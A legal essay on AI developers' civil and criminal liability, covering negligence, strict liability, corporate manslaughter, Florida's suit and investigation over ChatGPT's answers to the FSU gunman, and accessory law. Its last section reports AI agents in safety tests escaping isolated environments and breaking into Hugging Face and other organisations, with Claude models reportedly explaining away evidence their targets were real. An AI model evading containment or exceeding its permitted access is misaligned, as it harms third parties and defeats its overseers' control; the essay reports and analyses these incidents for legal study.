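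Weil doubts that courts would find it negligent to release the harmful chatbot at all, though in principle they could. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects them to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little is known about controlling it.

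Weil would solve the problem of outside benefits by having the government subsidise useful AI and make developers pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular risky answer. If the developer has to pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses, it will train the model to refuse too often, however much public money it receives. A subsidy for each useful answer would solve this, but would be very hard to run.

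The same difficulty arises with misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one student learns to break into a digital wallet. He thinks few courts would make the developer pay just because the model taught well. Under negligence, a court can ask whether the developer ignored a warning sign. The argument is strongest against a general rule of strict liability, which few people propose. Weil's case is strongest where an AI system injures outsiders, who cannot protect themselves by choosing another developer. Setzer and Raine, however, were both users.

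Strict liability has a clearer advantage in matters of proof. The evidence of what a developer did is inside the company, and a claimant may be unable to prove that any particular precaution would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. Courts already allow this inference for some accidents. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window did not have to show what the staff had done wrong.

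This would help the families in cases like *Raine*, although they would still have to prove causation. It would not help a patient who followed a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, because even a carefully built model will sometimes make such mistakes. Ramakrishnan accepts that result, but it leaves the patient with the whole loss. He also wants judges to widen the duty of care, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. A customer defrauded by a sales chatbot might otherwise have nobody to sue.

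Requiring proof of fault usefully makes claimants look for it. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that lawyers investigating cars for injured clients have helped bring about recalls. Under strict liability, the Raines would have less need to investigate how OpenAI made its decisions, although the prospect of punitive damages would still give them a reason to.

The model bill avoids some of these disputes by covering only disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill applies to developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence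 or a defect. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The bill rests on an old rule that makes people strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts have been reluctant to extend the rule and have generally not applied it to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use. Legislators can overcome both obstacles. Ramakrishnan would still object that it is hard to say which of a model's abilities are abnormally dangerous, since finding flaws in software can help either an attacker or a defender. The bill largely avoids this problem by looking at the harm. As a result, a careful developer could owe nothing for 99 deaths but have to pay for all 100 if one more person died.

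For ordinary injuries to users, a negligence rule that lets courts infer fault from a malfunction seems better, because it compensates victims in the clearest cases without discouraging useful answers. Strict liability is more attractive for catastrophes, where victims are mostly outsiders and proof may be hardest to find. But developers are also least likely to be able to pay for a catastrophe.

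In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier doubts that judges and state legislators should settle these questions while safety practices are still developing. He worries that judges lack the technical knowledge and that dozens of state laws would burden small companies most. Weil replies that strict liability doesn't require courts to judge what a careful developer would have done, so it gives companies much the same incentive in every state. His point holds for fault, but courts would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm.

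### Europe chooses, and England reviews

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, expressly including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and does not require victims to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss.

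The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a rule close to Ramakrishnan's proposal. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. In most circumstances it can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

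English law is less settled. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as "goods or electricity", which may not include an online chatbot. Until the law changes, a family in England may therefore have to prove negligence in a case where a family in France would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act, including how it should deal with software and AI.

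### When a known defect becomes a crime

None of these civil rules depends on what the developer actually knew, but homicide prosecutions often do. Prosecutors may find it easier to show a guilty state of mind in an individual than in a company.

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. A year later prosecutors said there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

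The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings eight months after prosecutors cleared Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two people to one and had done too little to check that the remaining driver was watching the road.

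These facts make a good case for negligence. A homicide charge against Uber would have needed proof of a more serious failure, and Vasquez's inattention gave prosecutors a simpler case against her. According to Just Security, the decision not to charge Uber suggests that prosecutors will struggle to convict a technology's creators unless they foresaw the danger or ignored a known one. The outcome is uncomfortable because Uber had designed a system that depended on a bored person staying alert.

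*People v Knoller* (2007) is an example of a successful prosecution for ignoring a danger. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock and needed muzzles and training. The dogs had bitten, lunged or got out of control about 30 times, and Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She still took them through the building without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple.

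The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge, reasoning that murder required Knoller to know that death was highly probable. An appeal court held that disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. California's Supreme Court rejected both views and held that she had to be aware that she was endangering someone's life. She eventually received a sentence of 15 years to life. Under this test, warning a developer that its product sometimes gives wrong answers would matter much less than warning it that those answers could kill.

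Companies can also commit homicide in California. In 2020 the power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a worn hook on an old power line broke and started a wildfire. As with the Pinto, the criminal penalty was tiny compared with the civil payments. PG&E was fined about $3.5m, while it had agreed to a $13.5bn settlement with the victims of several fires.

English courts can convict someone of manslaughter even if they never noticed the risk, as they did the anaesthetist in *Adomako*. The prosecution has to prove that a sufficiently bad breach of duty caused the death and that there was a serious and obvious risk of death.

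The Court of Appeal limited this last requirement in *R v Rose* (2017). An optometrist had failed to look properly at the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of a fatal build-up of fluid in the brain. The court quashed her manslaughter conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown her. On the same reasoning, a developer that skips a safety test may be plainly negligent but escape a manslaughter conviction because it never found the danger. Prosecutors would have to rely on an offence of failing to test, if the legislature had created one.

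Until 2008, an English prosecutor who charged a company with manslaughter also had to prove that one very senior person in it was guilty of the crime. This made it hard to convict a large company whose failures involved many people. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The trial of its operator collapsed because the evidence did not establish that anyone senior enough was guilty.

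The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 changed the test. A company is guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial part of the breach. The jury can consider whether the company's culture encouraged people to ignore safety rules. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and the court can make the company publicise its conviction.

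The Act covers services as well as goods, and can apply to an American developer if the fatal injury happens in the United Kingdom. But the first company convicted under it, in 2011, had only eight employees. It had sent a geologist into an unsupported pit, which collapsed. Most later convictions have also involved small companies, where the senior managers are close to the work.

A death by suicide raises a further difficulty for prosecutors. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin had not caused the death of the adult who freely chose to inject it. A developer could argue that a user's suicide was also a free choice. The argument is weaker if the user was a child or seriously ill, but it could prevent a manslaughter conviction even when a civil court would award damages.

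### One death, three states of knowledge

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy with her prescription medicine. The chatbot tells her the combination is safe. She takes both and dies, and doctors are certain that the combination killed her. The chatbot's answer is the same in each version below, but the developer's knowledge differs.

| What the developer knew | Compensation | Punitive damages in the US | Homicide prosecution |
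| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, despite careful testing | Possible under strict liability, unlikely under negligence | No | No |
| The model sometimes gets medicines wrong | Likely if a reasonable precaution was missing | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The model was wrong about this combination, and managers ignored warnings | Very likely | Likely | Justified, if the evidence is good enough |

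If the developer knew nothing of the fault despite testing thousands of combinations and following good practice, Nadia's family could still recover under the European directive, unless the developer proved that nobody could have found the fault. In an American state that relies on negligence, the family would probably lose, although Ramakrishnan's inference might get their case to a jury. If the developer knew nothing because it had not tested medical answers at all, the negligence claim would be strong, but *Rose* would be an obstacle to a manslaughter prosecution in England.

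Now suppose the developer knew that its chatbot gave a dangerous answer to about one medical question in a million. With 100 million such questions a year, it could expect about 100 dangerous answers, and might be practically certain that someone would eventually die. But carmakers know that some of their customers will die, and prosecutors do not charge them with homicide for selling cars. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and this risk may well be justified if the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes and the developer has taken sensible precautions. Damages suit this case because a court can make the developer pay for harm caused by a missing filter without condemning the whole service.

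In the last version, the developer had received 30 reports that the chatbot approved this combination. Two people had gone to hospital. The head of safety told senior managers that the next user might die and engineers could block the answer in a day. The managers decided to wait until after a product launch, and Nadia died the following week.

The family should now recover compensation under almost any rule, and an American jury could add punitive damages. An English court could award punitive damages only if the managers had calculated that the delay would be profitable. The case also resembles *Knoller*, because the managers had been told explicitly that a life was in danger. In England, the decision by senior management and the obvious risk of death would support a charge of corporate manslaughter.

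Prosecutors would still have to prove that the managers had read and understood the warnings, and that blocking the answer would have saved Nadia. As in the Simpson trials, the evidence might be enough for damages but not for a conviction. The developer might also argue, as Ford did in Indiana, that it was already working on a repair. Messages showing that managers chose the launch date over a one-day repair would be the best evidence against that defence.

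## Is a developer liable when a user commits a crime with its model?

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded six other people at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student, is charged with murder and could face the death penalty. He had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and the campus. Florida has since opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, sued it, proposed new offences for companies like it and asked a court to restrict its new models.

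### What Florida has done

Attorney General James Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation into OpenAI on April 21, 2026, after prosecutors read the chat logs. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His office demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of its managers and a list of the employees working on ChatGPT.

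OpenAI denied any responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual information that was widely available to the public and did not encourage anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

On June 1 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busy and what would bring a school shooting national attention. It also alleges that less than a day before the attack he asked what would happen if there was a mass shooting at the university, and that minutes before it ChatGPT explained how to operate his Glock handgun.

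Florida's claims against OpenAI include deceptive marketing, negligence, gross negligence and defective design. The state wants damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its consumer-protection statute. Under that statute, a violation is willful even if the company merely should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida could therefore punish OpenAI for carelessness without proving that anyone there knew of the danger.

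OpenAI moved the case to a federal court, arguing that the state was relying on a federal law about children's privacy. In September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned the case to state court.

On September 8 Uthmeier proposed a new corporate offence, under which a company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system could be guilty if the system took part in a crime. The offence would cover any company with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, so it could reach deployers as well as developers. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida as possible penalties. Legislators cannot consider the proposal until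 March 2027 unless there is a special session. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend.

On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The state also relied on incidents in which OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems without any user asking them to. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, not for one company (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

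Victims have also brought civil claims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued in May. In October OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three such suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). When Uthmeier proposed the new offence in September, his criminal investigation was still open and had not led to a charge against OpenAI.

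### Would a person in ChatGPT's place face a murder charge?

Florida treats someone who helps with a crime as guilty of the crime itself, which is why Uthmeier spoke of murder. His announcement did not mention the helper's state of mind, but Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to take place. The helper must also have said or done something that was meant to help and did help.

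Suppose Ikner had put his questions to Ben, a friend who knows a lot about guns. Ben tells him when the student union is busy and discusses how the press covers shootings. The next day Ikner asks how to work a Glock, and Ben tells him. Ben is guilty as an accomplice to murder if he realised what Ikner was planning and wanted to help, but only foolish if he took the questions for morbid curiosity.

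A prosecutor might well charge Ben, because a jury could infer from the order of the questions that he understood. Uthmeier's remark is therefore reasonable as a statement about charges. Convicting Ben would be much harder, because the prosecution would have to rule out any reasonable possibility that he had not seen how the questions fit together.

Ben's guilt would also not settle whether OpenAI is guilty. If Ben worked in a gun shop and answered as part of his job, an American court could often treat his knowledge as the shop's. But ChatGPT is not an employee, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind that could count as OpenAI's. Prosecutors would need a human at the company who had the required knowledge and intention. Uthmeier seems to accept this. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that he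 is asking how much OpenAI's executives knew about the crimes and how involved they were.

### What an accomplice must know and intend

Accessory liability is criminal liability for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. According to Just Security, US law generally requires a deliberate act to further the crime, done with the purpose of making it succeed, so knowing that a customer may break the law is not enough.

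The leading English case is *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee was at the front door of a house, urging his friend on, when the friend stabbed a man to death in the hallway. The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jogee of murder if he had realised his friend might use the knife to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong and that judges had been making the same mistake for about thirty years. An accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime, and must know any facts that make the conduct criminal. Foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intention. At a retrial, a jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

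Under English law, an accessory can intend to help with a crime without caring whether it happens. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge clerk told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the conviction of the clerk's employer for helping with the offence. One judge, Patrick Devlin, added that someone who sells a gun for use in a murder may be guilty even if he is interested only in the money. An American jury would more likely need evidence that the seller wanted the murder to succeed.

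Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 create three English offences of encouraging or assisting crime. They apply even if nobody goes on to commit the crime.

| Rule | What the helper must have in mind | Must the main crime happen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Jogee* | Intention to help or encourage the crime | Yes |
| Section 44 | Intention to help or encourage an offence, which foresight alone does not prove | No |
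| Section 45 | Belief that an offence will happen and that the act will help or encourage it | No |
| Section 46 | Belief that one or more of several offences will happen, without necessarily knowing which, and that the act will help or encourage them | No |

Read literally, section 46 could make it a crime to launch a model, because a company with 100 million users can be practically certain that some of them will use it to write threats or fraudulent emails. But phone companies and stationers can be just as certain that some of their customers are criminals, and Parliament can hardly have meant for those businesses to be prosecuted.

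The Act deals with this mainly through section 50, which protects a defendant who proves that it was reasonable to act as it did. The court considers how serious the expected crime was and why the defendant acted. Releasing a useful model with sensible safeguards should easily count as reasonable. The defence might fail if a company learned that fraudsters had become the main customers for one of its services and kept selling it to them. The test is therefore much the same as in negligence, except that the defendant bears the burden of proof.

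A prosecutor in the Florida case would still have to prove intent. OpenAI may have expected some user to plan an attack, but that is different from intending to help Ikner. Nobody at OpenAI had the state of mind that *Jogee* or American law requires unless an employee read his conversation before the shooting or a manager had chosen to help people like him.

### Backpage and FedEx

Two American prosecutions show what evidence can prove a company's intention. Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution, and federal prosecutors charged seven people connected with it in 2018. Two officers, including the chief executive, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted two more of conspiring to promote prostitution, convicted co-founder Michael Lacey only of money laundering, and acquitted two less senior managers.

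Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Officials had repeatedly warned it about these pharmacies, and it allegedly kept delivering for some even after their operators had been arrested or convicted. A rival, UPS, had paid $40m to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial, and the prosecutors dropped the case after four days. They did not explain why, but the judge had just asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

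Just Security draws three factors from these cases: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around crime. The table also applies them to ChatGPT, using Florida's allegations.

| Factor | Backpage | FedEx | ChatGPT and the shooting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How specific was the help? | Staff rewrote advertisements and coached advertisers to avoid detection | FedEx delivered parcels as usual | ChatGPT answered Ikner's own questions about his gun and campus |
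| Who benefited? | Mainly people selling illegal services | Mostly lawful customers | Mostly lawful users |
| What was the business built for? | Profiting from prostitution advertisements | General delivery | General assistance, though Florida alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety |

OpenAI looks much more like FedEx on the last two factors. The model's specific answers make OpenAI look more like Backpage, but they are weaker evidence of knowledge than they would be if a person had written them. An employee who rewrites an advertisement to hide its meaning must have understood it, whereas a model can fit its answer to a user's plan without any employee knowing about the plan. The Backpage comparison would be much closer if OpenAI's staff had seen conversations like Ikner's and adjusted the model to give better answers.

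A company can also reveal its intention through what it sells and how much. In *Direct Sales v United States* (1943), a drug company had supplied a doctor in a small South Carolina town with thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. Three years earlier, in *United States v Falcone*, the Court had refused to convict people who sold sugar and yeast that ended up in illegal stills. Unlike sugar and yeast, morphine was restricted and obviously dangerous, and the size of the orders showed that it wasn't all going to patients. A developer that sold unrestricted access to a hacking model, and saw one customer attack thousands of networks with it, would be closer to the morphine seller.

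Federal prosecutors have shown little interest in extending these rules. Just Security quotes a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, who said in 2025 that developers of neutral tools who had no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was talking about cryptocurrency software, and his speech does not bind Florida.

### Can a victim sue a company for helping?

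Someone who helps with a wrong can be sued as well as prosecuted, and in civil cases too, American courts usually require more than indifference. On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman from the terrorist group Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit but had not done enough to remove it.

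The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023). Civil aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user, their recommendation systems matched content to users regardless of what the content was, and the family had not linked the companies' services to this attack. The Court relied on similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), when it held that Mexico could not sue American gunmakers merely for failing to stop sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels.

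The Florida victims can distinguish *Taamneh* to some extent. Twitter carried messages that other people had written, whereas ChatGPT composed its own answers, and Ikner allegedly used one of them minutes before he fired. That help was far closer to the crime than Twitter's. But their case on knowledge is weaker than the *Taamneh* plaintiffs', because Twitter knew that Islamic State was using its service, while OpenAI says it could not have known what Ikner planned.

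*Taamneh* interpreted one federal statute and does not control state negligence claims. The Court mentioned that people generally have no duty to rescue others from harm, but each state's courts decide when its law imposes a duty of care.

### When must a company guard against someone else's crime?

Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on whether it should have taken precautions against users like Ikner, not on whether anyone there knew of his plan. But judges, especially in England, are cautious about making one person pay for another's crime.

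In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders escaped at night from an island where they were working, allegedly while the three officers supervising them were asleep. They damaged a yacht as they tried to get away. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe a duty to the yacht's owner because they had control over the boys and it was foreseeable that boys escaping from an island might take a boat.

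In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), by contrast, the House of Lords held that the defendant was not liable. Littlewoods had bought an old cinema in Scotland and left it empty before demolition. Intruders started a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods did not know that people had been trying to light fires there. Lord Goff said there was no general duty to prevent others from causing harm, but he recognised exceptions. One of his examples was a person who stores a large quantity of fireworks in an unlocked shed, where mischievous boys find them and start a fire.

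OpenAI can suspend an account, but it does not control its users the way the officers controlled the boys. A claimant in England would do better to compare a badly protected model with the fireworks. That argument is quite strong for a model that gives anyone instructions for making a nerve agent, but weak for facts about handguns that Ikner could have found in a manual.

Florida's courts are more open to such claims. In *McCain v Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a company owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk". In *Kitchen v K-Mart* (1997), a shop had sold a rifle to an obviously drunk man, who then shot and paralysed his former girlfriend. The court allowed her to recover damages from the shop. The shop could be liable without knowing that he would shoot anyone, because the danger of selling a gun to a drunk man was plain.

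Even words can create such a risk. In *Weirum v RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld an award against the station because its broadcasts had encouraged people to drive dangerously.

The victims in Florida can also point to a warning. In January 2025, three months before the shooting, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Joshi has accused OpenAI of knowing that such a thing would happen again. That knowledge would fall far short of establishing accessory liability, because it would not show that OpenAI intended to help the next attacker. The Las Vegas attack is still relevant to negligence, since it shows what kind of misuse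 a careful developer should have been testing for.

OpenAI could still invoke free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company. The closest precedent is probably *Rice v Paladin* (1997), which concerned *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a hired killer followed when he murdered three people in Maryland. A federal appeal court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the case helps Joshi less than it first appears to.

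### Refusing, reviewing and reporting

If OpenAI did owe a duty of care, the court would have to decide what that duty required. ChatGPT could have refused to answer, an employee could have reviewed the conversation, or the company could have called the police. Uthmeier thinks Ikner's questions should at least have led to a report. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that someone who is afraid of school shootings might easily ask what would happen after one.

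Both have a point, because even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when the crime is rare. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a mass shooting, and a filter catches all ten but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand will be correct.

Reporting every alert would send the police to thousands of harmless people and might hide the ten dangerous ones. Refusing to explain how a gun works does an innocent user little harm, and a company of OpenAI's size could afford to have somebody read 10,000 conversations. Reasonable care might therefore require a refusal or a human review in many cases where it would not require a report.

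The courts are also least willing to impose a duty to report or warn. California's Supreme Court did impose a duty to protect in *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), where a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did so. The court held that a therapist who should recognise such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. A Florida appeal court declined to follow it in *Boynton v Burglass* (1991). In *Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009), the House of Lords held that a council had no duty to warn a man that it was meeting his violent neighbour to discuss eviction, although the neighbour killed him after the meeting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies having had a duty to warn.

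The victims can most easily argue that ChatGPT should have refused to answer, but Ikner might then have found the same facts elsewhere and carried out the attack anyway. A call to the police the previous day would have been more likely to save the victims, but it is harder to show that OpenAI had a duty to make one.

An accomplice could not rely on the same argument about causation. Under *Jogee*, the prosecution has to prove that the accused helped or encouraged the killer, but it does not have to prove that the killing would have failed otherwise. Accessory liability is therefore harder to prove than negligence as to the defendant's state of mind, but easier as to causation. In Florida, this means the victims' problem is proving causation, while the state prosecutors' problem is proving state of mind.

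The case for requiring a developer to report a user is stronger once an employee has seen the danger. In 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. A negligence claim would be easier to base on that decision than on a conversation nobody had read, because a court can ask whether a careful reviewer would have decided the same way. Even a negligent decision would not make the staff accomplices, since they were trying to stop the misuse of their product.

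If the victims win, OpenAI may have to pay for the whole loss. In *Merrill Crossings v McDonald* (1997), which arose from a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a negligent company could not reduce its damages by assigning part of the blame to the gunman. Florida's legislature has since changed this rule for owners of premises, but that change does not cover chatbots.

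### Tools made for crime

Criminal intention is much easier to prove against someone who builds a tool for criminals than against a general-purpose developer. In 2023, a seller on hacker forums advertised a chatbot called WormGPT for writing fraudulent emails. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier. The seller, rather than EleutherAI, chose the criminal purpose, since people could use GPT-J for almost anything.

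English law already has offences that cover people who sell tools for crime. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud. Prosecutors do not need to find a victim or wait for a buyer to defraud somebody. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 goes further for hacking tools, because a supplier can be guilty if they only believe that the tool is likely to help someone commit an offence. This is a problem for security researchers, who need many of the same tools as criminals. Guidance therefore tells English prosecutors to consider whether a tool has a legitimate market and how widely people use it for lawful purposes.

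The British government applied the idea to AI in the Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced in February 2025. Some offenders had been adapting image models to produce sexual images of children. Making or possessing such images was already illegal, but the law did not clearly cover the software. The bill as introduced made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It defined a generator as anything "made or adapted" for creating such images or making them easier to create.

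Those words distinguish fairly well between the people involved. Suppose a company publishes a general image model, and a user named Carl trains a copy of it on abuse images and sells the result. Carl has adapted the model and supplied it. The company's model can be misused, but the company did not make it for that purpose. If the company had deliberately trained the model on abuse images to attract paying customers, it would be in the same position as Carl.

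An offence based on purpose can still cover people it shouldn't if lawmakers draft it carelessly. Developers and child-protection groups need to know whether an ordinary model can produce abuse images, but any test that produces one creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed changes to the bill that would let authorised testers carry out these checks. Developers that cannot test legally are less likely to discover that their models can produce such images.

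Florida has so far concentrated on people who create AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and in March 2026 it increased the penalty for doing so. An offence aimed at the tool lets the state act earlier, before the seller has distributed the means of making thousands of images.

### What should Florida's new offence require?

Uthmeier's proposal would also cover general-purpose models, so its most important omission is the state of mind a developer must have to be guilty. If any crime involving a chatbot were enough, every large developer would eventually be guilty, however careful it was. A conviction would be little evidence of how the company had behaved, and the fines would work mostly as a tax on having many users. It would be hard to justify suspending a useful service statewide because one customer committed fraud.

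If prosecutors had to prove that the company intended to help with a crime, the offence would be fair but would add little to accessory liability. It would have covered Backpage, which prosecutors could already charge, and would probably not cover OpenAI.

Recklessness is a better middle position. The state would have to prove that senior people knew the model was giving practical help to users who appeared to be planning serious violence, and that they left it that way without justification. This would resemble the test in *Knoller*, the case about the fatal dog attack. A developer that had investigated earlier cases and was testing a reasonable fix would not be guilty, even if another attack happened before the fix was ready. Florida could not use such a law to convict OpenAI over Ikner, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the event. Had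 the law already been in force, Florida would have needed evidence that managers had seen similar conversations before April 2025 and decided to leave the answers unchanged.

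## Who answers when an AI agent does what would be a crime for a person?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A person who did the same could go to prison. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

### Break-ins during safety tests

OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could exploit flaws in software, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got round the controls and searched outside systems for the answers. At Hugging Face they obtained some private data and login credentials. About 700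 agents took part in the attack, according to an independent review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and concluded that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It blamed its own safeguards as well as the models' behaviour. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

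Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and, according to Above the Law, contacted law enforcement before it knew where the attack had come from. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face did not sue, which Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

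The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident, from January. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Two of the first three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

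Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It has notified all the affected organisations and given METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate.

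### Why the hacking offences do not fit

The main English offence is in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It applies if either the accused or the target computer is in the country. The table compares a human hacker with the OpenAI employees who started the test, as if Hugging Face's computers had been in London.

| What the prosecution must prove | Human hacker | OpenAI's employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
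| The accused caused a computer to perform a function | Yes | Yes, by starting the test |
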